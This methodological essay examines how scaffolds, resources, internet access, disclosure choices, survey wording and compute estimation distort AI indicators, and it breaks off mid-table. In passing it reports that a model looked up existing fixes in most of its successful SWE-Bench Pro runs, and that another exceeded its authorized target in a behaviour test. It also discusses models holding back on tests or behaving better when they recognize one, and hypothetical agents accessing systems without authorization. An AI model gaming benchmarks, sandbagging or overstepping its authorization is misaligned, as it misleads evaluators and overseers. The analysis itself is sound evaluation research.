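Agent benchmark scores also depend on the computers that run the tests. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task, and Anthropic's system had shut down any task that exceeded its allowance, even for a moment. The team ran one Claude model, with the same scaffold and tasks, under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit.

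Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of runs under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources. The score hardly changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. With no limit, errors fell another 1.6 points, to 0.5%, but the score rose almost 4 points, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole increase. The extra memory also let the model use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. In total, the score was 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement, a statistically significant difference.

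On one statistics task, some models first install the standard Python packages and, under a strict memory limit, run out of memory before writing any code. Others succeed by doing the mathematics with Python's built-in functions. Strict limits favor methods that use few resources, while generous limits favor models that make use of the extra resources, so changing the limit can change how models rank.

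In a smaller experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends skepticism about differences of less than 3 points between models on agent benchmarks until the testers have documented and matched their setups. That threshold is sensible when resources differ slightly, but Anthropic's own 6-point result shows that larger differences in resources may need a wider margin.

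Internet access can have an even larger effect. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, examined runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and found that the model had looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successful attempts. After Cursor hid the projects' later history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

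If the 63% applies to the same set of runs, Opus 4.8 looked up the fix for tasks worth about 55 points, but its score fell only 14 points when it could no longer do so. It could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks by itself, so counting every looked-up fix as a false success would greatly overstate how much the lookups inflated its score. The lookups also hid part of the gap between the two models, which grew from 12 points to 19 without them.

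### Changes in how developers report the same benchmark

Developers often change several test conditions between releases while keeping the benchmark's name. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported results on 489 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and gave the model a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and switched reasoning off. For Claude Opus 4.6, it switched reasoning back on and averaged the score over 25 trials. For Opus 4.7, it used maximum reasoning effort and averaged over 5 trials. The number of trials affects only the noise in the score, but tools and reasoning can change the expected score.

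OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks, which Epoch attributes to infrastructure problems. A model that passes 70% of those 477 tasks would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it could pass. Leaving out those 23 tasks could therefore account for a gap of about 3 points between OpenAI's score and that of a company that ran all 500.

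Test conditions have also changed on AIME, a mathematics competition. OpenAI reported scores based on a majority vote over 64 answers for o1 and over 8 for o3. For GPT-5, it included results with tools and warned readers not to compare them directly with those of models without tools.

Developers' scores don't seem to be generally inflated, at least on GPQA Diamond. Epoch compared scores that developers had published or endorsed with its own runs of the same eight models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The developers' scores averaged 0.7 points higher, with a standard error of about 1 point. The 10-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 therefore seems unusual. But GPQA Diamond is simple to run, so this agreement is weak evidence about agent benchmarks, where testers have many more choices to make.

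Published scores can also change after a launch. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement and found changes to five metrics. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher figure came from a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI does not sell. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was considering restoring the old figure.

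### ARC-AGI-3 from launch to July 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest case of a scaffold changing an apparent trend. A model has to work out the rules and goal of each game without instructions. The scoring formula squares the ratio of a human baseline's action count to the model's, so a model that uses twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level. A scaffold that prevents wasted moves can therefore raise the score even if the model completes no additional levels.

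When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best score was 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A revision of the benchmark's paper in April put the best launch score at 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. The difference is only 0.13 points, but it matters when later progress is described as a multiple. A score of 30% is about 80 times the original figure and 60 times the revised one.

ARC Prize has also changed the human baseline from the second-best result among ten people to the median among those who completed the level. If the second-best person needs 40 actions, the median person 60 and a model 120, the model scores 11% with the old baseline and 25% with the new one.

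ARC-AGI-3 scores stayed very low during the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. A copy of ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and links to a change in the standard prompt, which now explicitly invites the model to carry information from one action to the next. Part of the later rise may come from that change. Rerunning Opus 4.7 with the new prompt would show how much.

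In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, almost four times the previous best. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private test of puzzle games, where The Decoder reports that it scored 43.4, statistically level with two other models. Witness's creator, Guanghan Ning, says the pattern fits training on similar games, but his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

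### Two scaffolds for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI thought that the official scaffold was holding its models back. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol's runs. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The scaffold also dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again.

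GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC Prize's 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI switched on two features of its API, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and compaction summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. OpenAI ran this test itself on the public games, while ARC Prize's official scores come from a semi-private set.

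On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize published results for the model with both kinds of scaffold. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and each model decides which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness adds the developer's own features for managing memory, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort:

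| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly changed Astra's score with the Provider Adapter, but with the Standard harness the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Astra also did better on the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking in visible notes, which the harness keeps. The result could also be partly chance, since ARC Prize runs each test only once.

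The 99.9% run cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 spent on the 62.7% run. On the combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the small units of text that models process) with the Provider Adapter and finished in less than a third of the time.

OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize accepted the result as valid but said that its two harnesses serve different purposes. The Standard harness is for comparing models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter is for measuring how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in the capabilities of leading models. It did not claim that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as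 efficiently as a human.

Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only the second score comes from the Standard harness. TNW, which admits it made the same comparison, says the like-for-like scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. Readers can still easily make this mistake from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, Opus 5 at 30.16% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in one column without naming the harness. A trend plotted from that column would mix two test conditions.

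### Separating the model from the scaffold

A two-by-two design solves this problem by testing an old and a new model with both an old and a new scaffold. Call the four scores a, b, c and d:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | a | c |
| New model | b | d |

The new model adds b − a with the old scaffold. The new scaffold adds c − a to the old model and d − b to the new one. If those two amounts differ, there is an interaction:

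interaction = (d − b) − (c − a)

The total change then has three parts:

d − a = (b − a) + (c − a) + interaction

On the semi-private games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the old scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% with the same scaffold and 99.9% with the new one, the Provider Adapter. Switching to Astra therefore added 55 points with the old scaffold, and switching scaffolds added another 37 for Astra. We don't know how much the new scaffold would have added for GPT-5.6 Sol, because its score with the Provider Adapter is missing.

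OpenAI's July experiment gives a rough idea. On the public games, the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25 points, or by a factor of 2.9. Adding 25 points to 7.8% gives 33%, and multiplying it by 2.9 gives 22%. Applying the same change in log-odds gives about 26%. With c at 26%, the total change of 92 points breaks down as follows:

| Part | Points |
|---|---|
| New model with the old scaffold | 55 |
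| New scaffold with the old model | 18 |
| Interaction | 19 |

The interaction is the extra benefit that Astra gets from the new scaffold, and it is not due to either the model or the scaffold alone. Astra added 74 points if we credit the interaction to the model, and 55 if we credit it to the scaffold. The interaction would be 12 points with c at 33%, and 22 or 23 points with c at 22%. An interaction can also be negative. Epoch found that scaffolds have an especially large effect on weaker models, the opposite of the pattern here.

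This estimate of c is weak. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games, so it is hard to know how a gain on one set would translate to the other. Astra's scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the new scaffold added 36 points, and at high effort it added 45.

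Strands Agents, an open-source project for building agents, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the project's scaffold, and TNW reports that the model completed every level with an Nvidia scaffold. If Opus 5 did equally well on the semi-private games with memory features like Astra's, a new scaffold alone could produce the entire rise from 30% in July to nearly 100% in September.

But those scaffolds are not the Provider Adapter, and ARC Prize's own results for Opus 5 do not confirm the scores. A scaffold can also contain a person's knowledge of a particular game. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made scaffold, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The useful test would be for ARC Prize to run GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 on the semi-private games with each developer's general memory features, the same reasoning effort and the same budget rules.

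Even a complete two-by-two design would not show why the new model is better. Broader reasoning and practice on similar games would both appear in b − a. Telling them apart requires a different test, such as Witness.

### Is better elicitation an artifact?

A gain from a new scaffold is a measurement artifact if the indicator is meant to compare models under fixed conditions. If the indicator is meant to track what people can do with deployed systems, the same gain is real, because a better scaffold lets them do more.

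ARC Prize uses a standard scaffold because it wants to measure the model's general intelligence and exclude the ingenuity of people who build a system for one task. It argues that a truly general model should solve the games with a minimal interface. A common scaffold also makes models easier to compare and limits the temptation to keep adjusting the software until the score rises.

A standard scaffold is not necessarily neutral, though. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning as they work, so a scaffold that discards it tests them under conditions that customers rarely use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether the official test used an older type of API for OpenAI's models that lacked features already available for Claude. If so, the common interface put OpenAI at a disadvantage. If developers train each new generation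 to rely more on retained reasoning, a fixed scaffold that discards it will increasingly understate progress.

A best-effort scaffold is easiest to justify when the question is about risk. A person who wants to misuse a model will choose the best tools available, and a test with a poor scaffold may miss a dangerous ability. Developers also have good reason to prefer this method, since it gives higher scores. But the method is expensive and difficult to reproduce, and if a tester tries 20 scaffolds and reports the best result, that result will be partly due to luck.

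François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, told OpenAI that he rejects scaffolds designed for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general features available to all of an API's users, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He concedes that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue." This compromise is reasonable for an individual score, but scores used to measure a trend must still be obtained under the same conditions.

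On a fixed basis, the score rises from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. On a deployed basis, the starting score should be higher than 7.8%, because OpenAI already used retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Using the rough estimates above, the deployed score rises from somewhere between 22% and 33% to 99.9%. The improvement is very large on both bases, but neither supports a rise from 7.8% to 99.9%.

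### Conditions that lower a score

A more capable model can score lower than an older one if its safeguards block some of the tasks. Suppose an old model completes 60% of a set of cybersecurity tasks and refuses none. A new model could complete 80% without safeguards, but its safeguards block a random 40% of the tasks. It scores 0.6 × 80%, or 48%, so it seems less capable than the old model even though it is more capable.

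Both 48% and 80% can be useful. The lower figure describes what a user of the public product can obtain, and the higher one describes what would be possible if somebody removed or bypassed the safeguards. Safeguards also affect tests of a model's behavior. OpenAI reports that in one such test, run without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases. The same model could produce a different result with the safeguards on.

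Tight budgets also lower scores. ARC Prize marks any task a model does not finish as incorrect, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Its testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but all 12 of Astra's runs cost more than $17,000. If older models had to stop at the limit and Astra did not, part of the difference in their scores comes from the budget.

A dollar limit also treats models differently because their prices differ. TNW puts Astra's price per token at two and a half times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the same budget would buy only 40% as many tokens from Astra. A fixed dollar budget suits a comparison of value for money, but a comparison of ability should give each model enough compute that more would no longer raise its score.

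Models may also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. If a model holds back on an ability test, its score will be too low, and if it behaves unusually well on a safety test, the result will be too reassuring. Testers can find refusals and exhausted budgets in their records, but this behavior is harder to correct for because a deliberately weak attempt can look the same as a genuine failure.

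## Changes in what is disclosed, asked and counted

Many AI indicators are based on figures that developers publish, business surveys or publicly known incidents, rather than on tests. These indicators can change when a developer stops publishing figures, a statistics office rewords a question or an old incident becomes public, even if AI systems and their use have not changed.

### When the largest models drop out of the record

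The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, tracks parameter counts using Epoch AI's list of notable models. According to the *Research and Development* chapter of the latest edition (2026), reported counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years. Training compute, however, has continued to rise.

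Stanford HAI says the flat line for parameter counts probably understates the real growth. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive models, whereas analysts can estimate compute without a developer's help. The same divergence could also appear if developers had stopped making models larger but were using more compute to train them, for instance by training on more data.

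The problem is selection by disclosure: a series built from published values tracks only the developers that publish them. Suppose that three developers each double the size of their models every year, and that each keeps any count above 1 trillion secret. In trillions of parameters, the record looks like this:

| Year | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | True maximum | Disclosed maximum |
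|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 (secret) | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 (secret) | 2 (secret) | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The true maximum quadruples while the disclosed maximum stays flat, so the loss of disclosure hides the growth. If a law then made all three developers publish in year 4, the disclosed maximum would jump from 1 to 8, which would exaggerate that year's growth because the largest model had only doubled in size.

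Averages have the same problem. The error in a disclosed average is:

disclosed average − true average = r·s·√((1 − p)/p)

Here p is the share of developers that disclose, s is the standard deviation of the true sizes, and r is the correlation between a model's size and whether its developer discloses it. In year 3, p is 1/3, s is 1.25 and r is −0.76, so the disclosed average is about 1.3 trillion too low (1 instead of 2.3). The error disappears if everyone discloses, or if disclosure is uncorrelated with size.

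In practice, disclosure does seem to be related to size. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models thought to have used the most compute come from the developers that are most secretive about it. Of the 13 companies in the index, only IBM ($10 million) and Writer ($7 to 8 million) disclosed what their flagship models cost to build. An average of disclosed costs would therefore be about $9 million per flagship model, based on two companies that sell mainly to businesses.

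Following the same developers from one year to the next can recover some of the lost information. In the example, B and C both publish in years 1 and 2, and their models double in size. C's model doubles again in year 3. These comparisons give the right growth rate even though the disclosed maximum is flat, but only because the developers that still publish are growing as fast as the others.

### The Transparency Index's fall from 58 to 40

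The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI developers disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities give each developer a point for every one of 100 yes-or-no criteria it meets, such as whether it reveals the size of its training data. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the fall, and its *Responsible AI* (2026), another chapter of the AI Index, reports it under the finding that AI companies grew less transparent.

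The two averages cover different companies. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 14 developers, but only nine of them appear again among the 13 in the 2025 edition:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
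| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

The nine companies' average fell by 6.1 points, about a third of the headline fall of 17.2. The other 11.1 points came from changes in the list of companies. The five that left had averaged 62.6 in 2024 and included that year's top scorer, with 85. The four newcomers averaged 21.5. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each.

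With only nine companies, a single company can change the result a lot. The average fall is 10.8 points without IBM and 2.3 without Mistral. The result also depends on which changes are averaged. A footnote in the 2025 paper lists the falls at Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, which average 15.5 points. Anyone who took those six for the whole matched group would wrongly conclude that the new list of companies had hardly affected the headline figure.

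### What matching the companies leaves unresolved

The way the researchers gathered information also changed. In 2024 every company wrote its own report on the 100 criteria, but in 2025 only seven did. The researchers searched public sources for information on the other six, with help from an AI agent. Stanford CRFM says 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier.

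Anthropic and Mistral were among the six. Together they account for 42 of the 55 points that the nine matched companies lost in total. The average for the seven that wrote their own reports in both years fell only from 56.0 to 54.1.

A company can score higher by writing its own report because it can include information that outsiders could not find. In 2025, many companies also clarified or added to their disclosures after the researchers showed them their draft scores, and the average score rose by 9.7 points. That is more than the whole fall among the nine matched companies.

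Ignoring Anthropic and Mistral would be a mistake, though. A company that stops writing reports may also be disclosing less, so keeping only the companies that still cooperate reintroduces selection by disclosure. Part of Mistral's fall is real, because its 2024 score was for a model anyone could download and its 2025 score was for a closed one.

Wan and colleagues tried to separate the companies' openness from the reporting method. They used six criteria that a company can meet only with something already public, such as downloadable model weights or a log of changes. Companies that wrote their own reports met 4.6 of the six on average, and the others met 3.5. Every company met the same two, so the averages on the remaining four are 2.6 and 1.5. Who wrote the report should hardly matter for these criteria, so the gap suggests that the companies that didn't write their own reports are less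 open. But four criteria are too few to show how much of the gap in total scores comes from the reporting method.

Matching companies also does not correct for changes to the criteria. Of the 100 criteria, nine stayed the same, 36 were altered and 55 were new. Some became harder to meet. In 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically worked to improve in the later stages of training. Others became easier. For example, companies now had to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, and they usually got credit if they lacked a figure but said who held it.

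A bridge run, in which the researchers score the nine companies' 2025 disclosures against the 2024 criteria, could show how much the new criteria matter. It would take 900 judgments, compared with 1,300 for the 2025 edition. The scores could still be too low, because the companies were answering the 2025 questions and might miss a point on a 2024 criterion just because nobody had asked about it.

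Some developers did stop disclosing particular facts. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider. In 2025 neither company disclosed the corresponding information for its new flagship model. Meta said it used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips for Llama 2, the model scored in 2024. For Llama 4, the model scored in 2025, it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use but not the number of chips. These examples are better evidence than the average that some developers became less open. The 17-point fall in the average is a poor estimate of how much less open the industry became.

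### The earlier rise from 37 to 58

The criteria did not change between 2023 and 2024, and the eight companies scored in both years gained an average of 19 points. But in 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 the companies wrote their own reports. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 criteria each during the 2024 process, which added 14.2 points to the average score.

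AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 75 in about half a year, although both scores were for the same model, Jurassic-2. OpenAI was also scored twice on one model, GPT-4, and gained only one point. The gains differed mainly because of what each company chose to disclose when asked.

The rise reflects a real increase in public information, but it doesn't show that companies were becoming more open without being asked. Companies could also earn some points without revealing a sensitive practice. For example, scores on the treatment of data workers rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more of the companies on the list said they used no outside data workers.

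For the six companies scored in all three years, the average rose from 36 in 2023 to 54 in 2024, then fell to 43 in 2025. The 2025 average was still 7 points above the 2023 level, despite the changes to the criteria. A comparison that begins in 2024 starts from an unusually high score.

### How a broader question raised business AI use

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. Its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels that each answer every 12 weeks for a year.

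Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to AI use "in any business function". The estimated share of businesses using AI rose from about 10% to about 18%. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share then stayed between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May.

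*The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, a post by the financial software company Ramp, quotes an account of interviews with people who had answered no to the AI question. Some turned out to be using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. Whether the old figure was an undercount depends on what it was meant to measure. A furniture maker that used AI only for its accounts could correctly say it did not use AI to produce goods or services.

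Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted a line with one bend to answers to the original question up to 5 October 2025. The estimated growth rate rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. At the faster rate, AI use would have risen by about 0.8 points in the ten weeks to mid-December, so the new wording probably accounts for about 7 points of the 8-point jump.

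An analyst who joined the two series without marking the break would see what looks like almost two years of growth in ten weeks, and business use would seem to grow much faster than other AI indicators. The earlier acceleration can't be due to the new wording, because the question had not yet changed. However, Poleg calls the date when that acceleration began exploratory, because it was selected using the data.

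Changing the question made figures from before November 2025 hard to compare with later ones, but growth within the old series or the new one is still valid. Ramp goes too far in saying that changing a question makes the earlier data essentially worthless. It also reports that a Census economist opposed the change because it broke the record of growth from 2023 to 2025.

There are two simple ways to join the series, and they give different answers. If the broader question adds a fixed group of businesses, the analyst should subtract 8 points from the new figures. If it multiplies the old figure by 1.8, the analyst should divide the new figures by 1.8, and growth of 4.4 points a year on the old question becomes 7.9 on the new one. A later rise of 4 points on the new question would then be about six months of growth at the earlier pace, instead of the eleven months implied by subtracting 8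 points.

During an overlap period, the Bureau could ask both questions, randomly assigning one wording to each half of a 200,000-business panel. Even if only one business in ten replied, each half would have 10,000 answers, and the difference between the two estimates would have a standard error of about half a percentage point (ignoring the survey's weights). One round would measure the size of the jump, but a second, after use had grown, would be needed to tell whether the difference stays fixed or grows in proportion to use.

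### Dates of events and dates of disclosure

A count can also change because events enter the record late. Stanford HAI reports 95 notable AI models released in 2025, down from 98 in 2024. These counts come from a copy of Epoch AI's database dated 12 February 2026, and Epoch keeps adding new and older models to the database.

The chapter lists 50 notable models for the United States and 30 for China in 2025, while Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter gives 59 and 35, probably because models were added to the database later. A model with authors in both countries counts once for each, so the increases represent at least nine extra models. If the 2024 total had stayed the same, the fall of 3 would have become a rise of at least 6. The 2024 total may have grown too, so it would be fairer to compare the 2025 models known in February 2026 with the 2024 models known in February 2025.

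Incident counts are even more sensitive to dates, because companies may take months to discover an incident or decide to disclose it. Suppose AI agents access outside systems without authorization twice a month from January to June. Companies disclose few of these cases at first, but in May one company reviews its old logs and discloses six at once.

| Month | Incidents that occurred | Incidents disclosed that month | Incidents from that month known by the end of June |
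|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| February | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| March | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| April | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| May | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| June | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 10 | 10 |

The true rate of incidents never changed, but the two ways of counting suggest opposite trends. Counting by date of disclosure gives two incidents in the first four months and eight in the last two, which looks like a sudden loss of control over AI agents, while counting by date of event gives a steady rate that halves in May, which looks like an improvement.

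The late dip in the count by event date is predictable, so analysts can correct for it:

estimated incidents = incidents known so far / share normally known by that age

If half of all incidents normally become public by the end of the month they occur in, one June incident known at the end of June suggests a true total of about two. This correction fails when the usual delay changes, as it would if companies started checking their logs more often. It also misses incidents that nobody ever discovers.

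Charting incidents by disclosure date can also link them to the wrong AI models. If an agent breaks into a computer system in April and its developer discloses the case in July, the chart puts it next to models released in July. An analyst might then blame a new model for something an older one did. The disclosure date is still the right choice for studying how quickly companies inform the public.

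### New duties to report

If N incidents occur and companies report a share q of them, the reported count is N·q. If 40 incidents occur every year, a law that raises the reported share from 25% to 75% raises the count from 10 to 30, even though the number of incidents stays the same. The count can rise further if the law also covers near misses or makes companies search for incidents they would otherwise overlook.

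California and the European Union have passed laws that require transparency about the risks of the most advanced AI. An analyst can check whether such a law explains a rise in reported incidents by comparing companies it covers with companies it does not. If reports triple in the covered group and stay level in the other, the rise probably comes from new reporting, provided the two groups release similar systems. The analyst can also check incidents that victims report, which a developer's duty to report should affect less.

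Before a reporting requirement takes effect, a low count of incidents can mean only that companies aren't reporting them. Wan and colleagues used seven criteria to assess how companies monitor their models after release, including how they report security incidents and misuse. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none of them. If a database listed no incidents from one of these companies, that would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

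A duty to disclose can also change scores on the Transparency Index. The EU now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues aligned their 2025 criteria with the official template and expect scores to rise starting with the 2026 edition. Such a rise would mean the public has more information, but it would not show that developers had become more willing to provide it.

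### Recording why a value is missing

A blank entry can have several causes, and each needs different treatment:

| Reason for the gap | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The developer refuses | It calls its parameter count a trade secret | Count the value as unknown, and publish the share of refusals |
| The developer lacks the figure | Its cloud provider holds the energy data | Ask whoever has it |
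| The question does not apply | It employs no outside data workers, so it has no wages to disclose | Leave it out of that average |
| Nobody asked, or a search found nothing | The company did not submit a report | Ask again before calling it a refusal |

A score of 0 or 1 for each criterion can't preserve all these differences, but the written reports contain some of them. In the 2025 edition, Anthropic's report calls the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 criteria. Amazon acknowledges that it does not publicly disclose the information for 33, and Google acknowledges the same for 30. Google also gives reasons, including the risk that compute and parameter figures together would reveal trade secrets.

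For a series such as parameter counts, the highest disclosed value is only a lower limit on the true maximum. A chart should label it that way and also show the share of models with a disclosed value. In the example with three developers, that share falls from 100% to 67% to 33%, so the flat line may not describe the largest models.

Matched samples need a similar record of which companies are missing, because the samples shrink with every edition and the companies that remain may be unusually cooperative. Publishing the matched average next to the average for all companies takes almost no extra work, and the gap between the two shows how much the list of companies affects the result. An overlap period takes more work, because people have to answer or score two sets of questions, and it is only possible while the old questions are still in use or the old answers are still available.

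## Training compute: estimates, definitions and revisions

Training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), measures an input to AI rather than a result, so analysts often use it to check whether more compute could explain a jump in capability. But the developers of most leading models no longer publish the figure, so it is usually an estimate. The estimate can change when analysts find better evidence, count different stages of training or include different models.

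### Counting the operations

For a language model, the simplest estimate is:

compute = 6·N·D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2·N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which brings the total to 6·N. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens:

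6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's paper gives the same figure, according to *Compute-intensive models*, a 2025 copy of part of Epoch AI's database.

In *Estimation*, the guide to its database's methods, Epoch AI says it prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because estimates from hardware usually need more assumptions. The total still depends on what is counted. Some sources count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total. Some models use only a few of their parts, called experts, for each token, so N, the parameter count, should include only the parameters in use.

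The formula can also produce a precise-looking answer from guesses. For ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Epoch AI applied it to 500 billion parameters and 8.35 trillion tokens and got 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch's notes call both inputs speculative and mention an 800-billion-parameter model in training at the same time. Using that size would give 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Yet Epoch's later list of the largest models labels the Doubao-pro estimate "high-precision", which seems to reflect the method more than the quality of the inputs.

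### Multiplying chips by time

If the developer has not disclosed the model's size or data, analysts can start from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch puts the usual range of utilization for large training runs at 30 to 50%.

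Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Over 95 days, the whole cluster could have performed 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed, so the estimate depends on the utilization:

| Utilization | Training compute |
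|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40% | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 50% | 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Epoch estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. The top of that interval is more than five times the bottom, even though GPT-4 is one of the most closely studied models.

Compute estimates also depend on the number format used in training, because chips work faster at lower precision. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model on one chip for one week but didn't report the format, which Epoch says could change the estimate by a factor of 4.

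Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, makes utilization harder to guess. Generating answers uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 5 to 20% utilization for this stage in its main text, but 1 to 10% in its appendix. If a cluster spent a month on reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, an analyst who assumed 40% would count four times as many operations as the cluster performed.

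### Working backwards from benchmark scores

For some models, outsiders know neither the size nor the hardware. Epoch has estimated the training compute of several of these from their benchmark scores, a method called imputation. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to convert the unknown model's score into a compute estimate, and takes the median across benchmarks.

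Epoch tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating them from the rest:

| Model left out | True compute | Estimate | Estimate divided by truth |
|---|---|---|---|
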